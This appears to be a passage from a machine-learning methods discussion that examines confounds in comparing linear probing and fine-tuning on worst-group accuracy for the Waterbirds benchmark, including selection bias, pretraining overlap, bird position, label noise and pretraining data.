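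Using group labels for selection can favor one method over another. A probe takes seconds to fit once the features are stored, so a researcher can try dozens of penalties and keep the one with the highest WGA, while each FT setting requires a full training run. The extra search benefits LP, and it also biases $\Delta$ if the researcher searches less on the largest backbones to save money. Selection without group labels avoids some of this but can lower accuracy slightly. LaBonte and colleagues lost no accuracy on Waterbirds when they selected by worst-class accuracy, but another criterion that needs no group labels, the bias-unsupervised validation score, led to a balancing method with a WGA of 79.9% instead of 81.1%.

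Bird photographs in the pretraining data are a particular problem for Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues found that an ImageNet backbone can do well on this dataset with only a new head. If larger backbones retain more of what they learned about bird species, LP's gain from size partly reflects the overlap between the pretraining data and Waterbirds. FT can learn about birds from the Waterbirds images, so it has less to gain from the overlap, and $\Delta$ would be too low. Repeating the experiment on CelebA or MultiNLI, where frozen features are much less adequate, would show whether the result is specific to birds.

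Another peculiarity of Waterbirds is the position of the birds. Rammohan and colleagues tested iFAM, which trains a ViT-B backbone and its attention on the target dataset, and measured a WGA of 96.1% on Waterbirds. On birds away from the center of the image, its WGA dropped by 18.2 points, compared with 10.6 points for their own method, which relies on frozen attention. Training the backbone may therefore teach it where birds usually appear, which would look like robustness on the standard test set. A separate score for off-center birds would reveal this.

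LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds also contains some incorrect labels, which they leave uncorrected, as is usual. Wrong test labels should have little effect on $\Delta$. If a share $e$ of a group's labels is wrong and the model is equally accurate on those images, every gain is multiplied by $1 - 2e$, so an error rate of 3% shrinks it by 6%. Wrong training labels could matter more, because they can make fine-tuning damage the features, as Ye and colleagues found, whereas frozen features can't change. Running the comparison with both original and corrected labels would show how much of $\Delta$ depends on the label errors.

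Finally, model size and pretraining data need separate tests. In Ghosal and colleagues' FT experiments, the gain in WGA from the smallest to the widest BiT network differed by 8.6 points depending on which of the two ImageNet collections was used for pretraining. A study that took its FT backbones from one collection and its LP backbones from the other could wrongly attribute that whole difference to the method.
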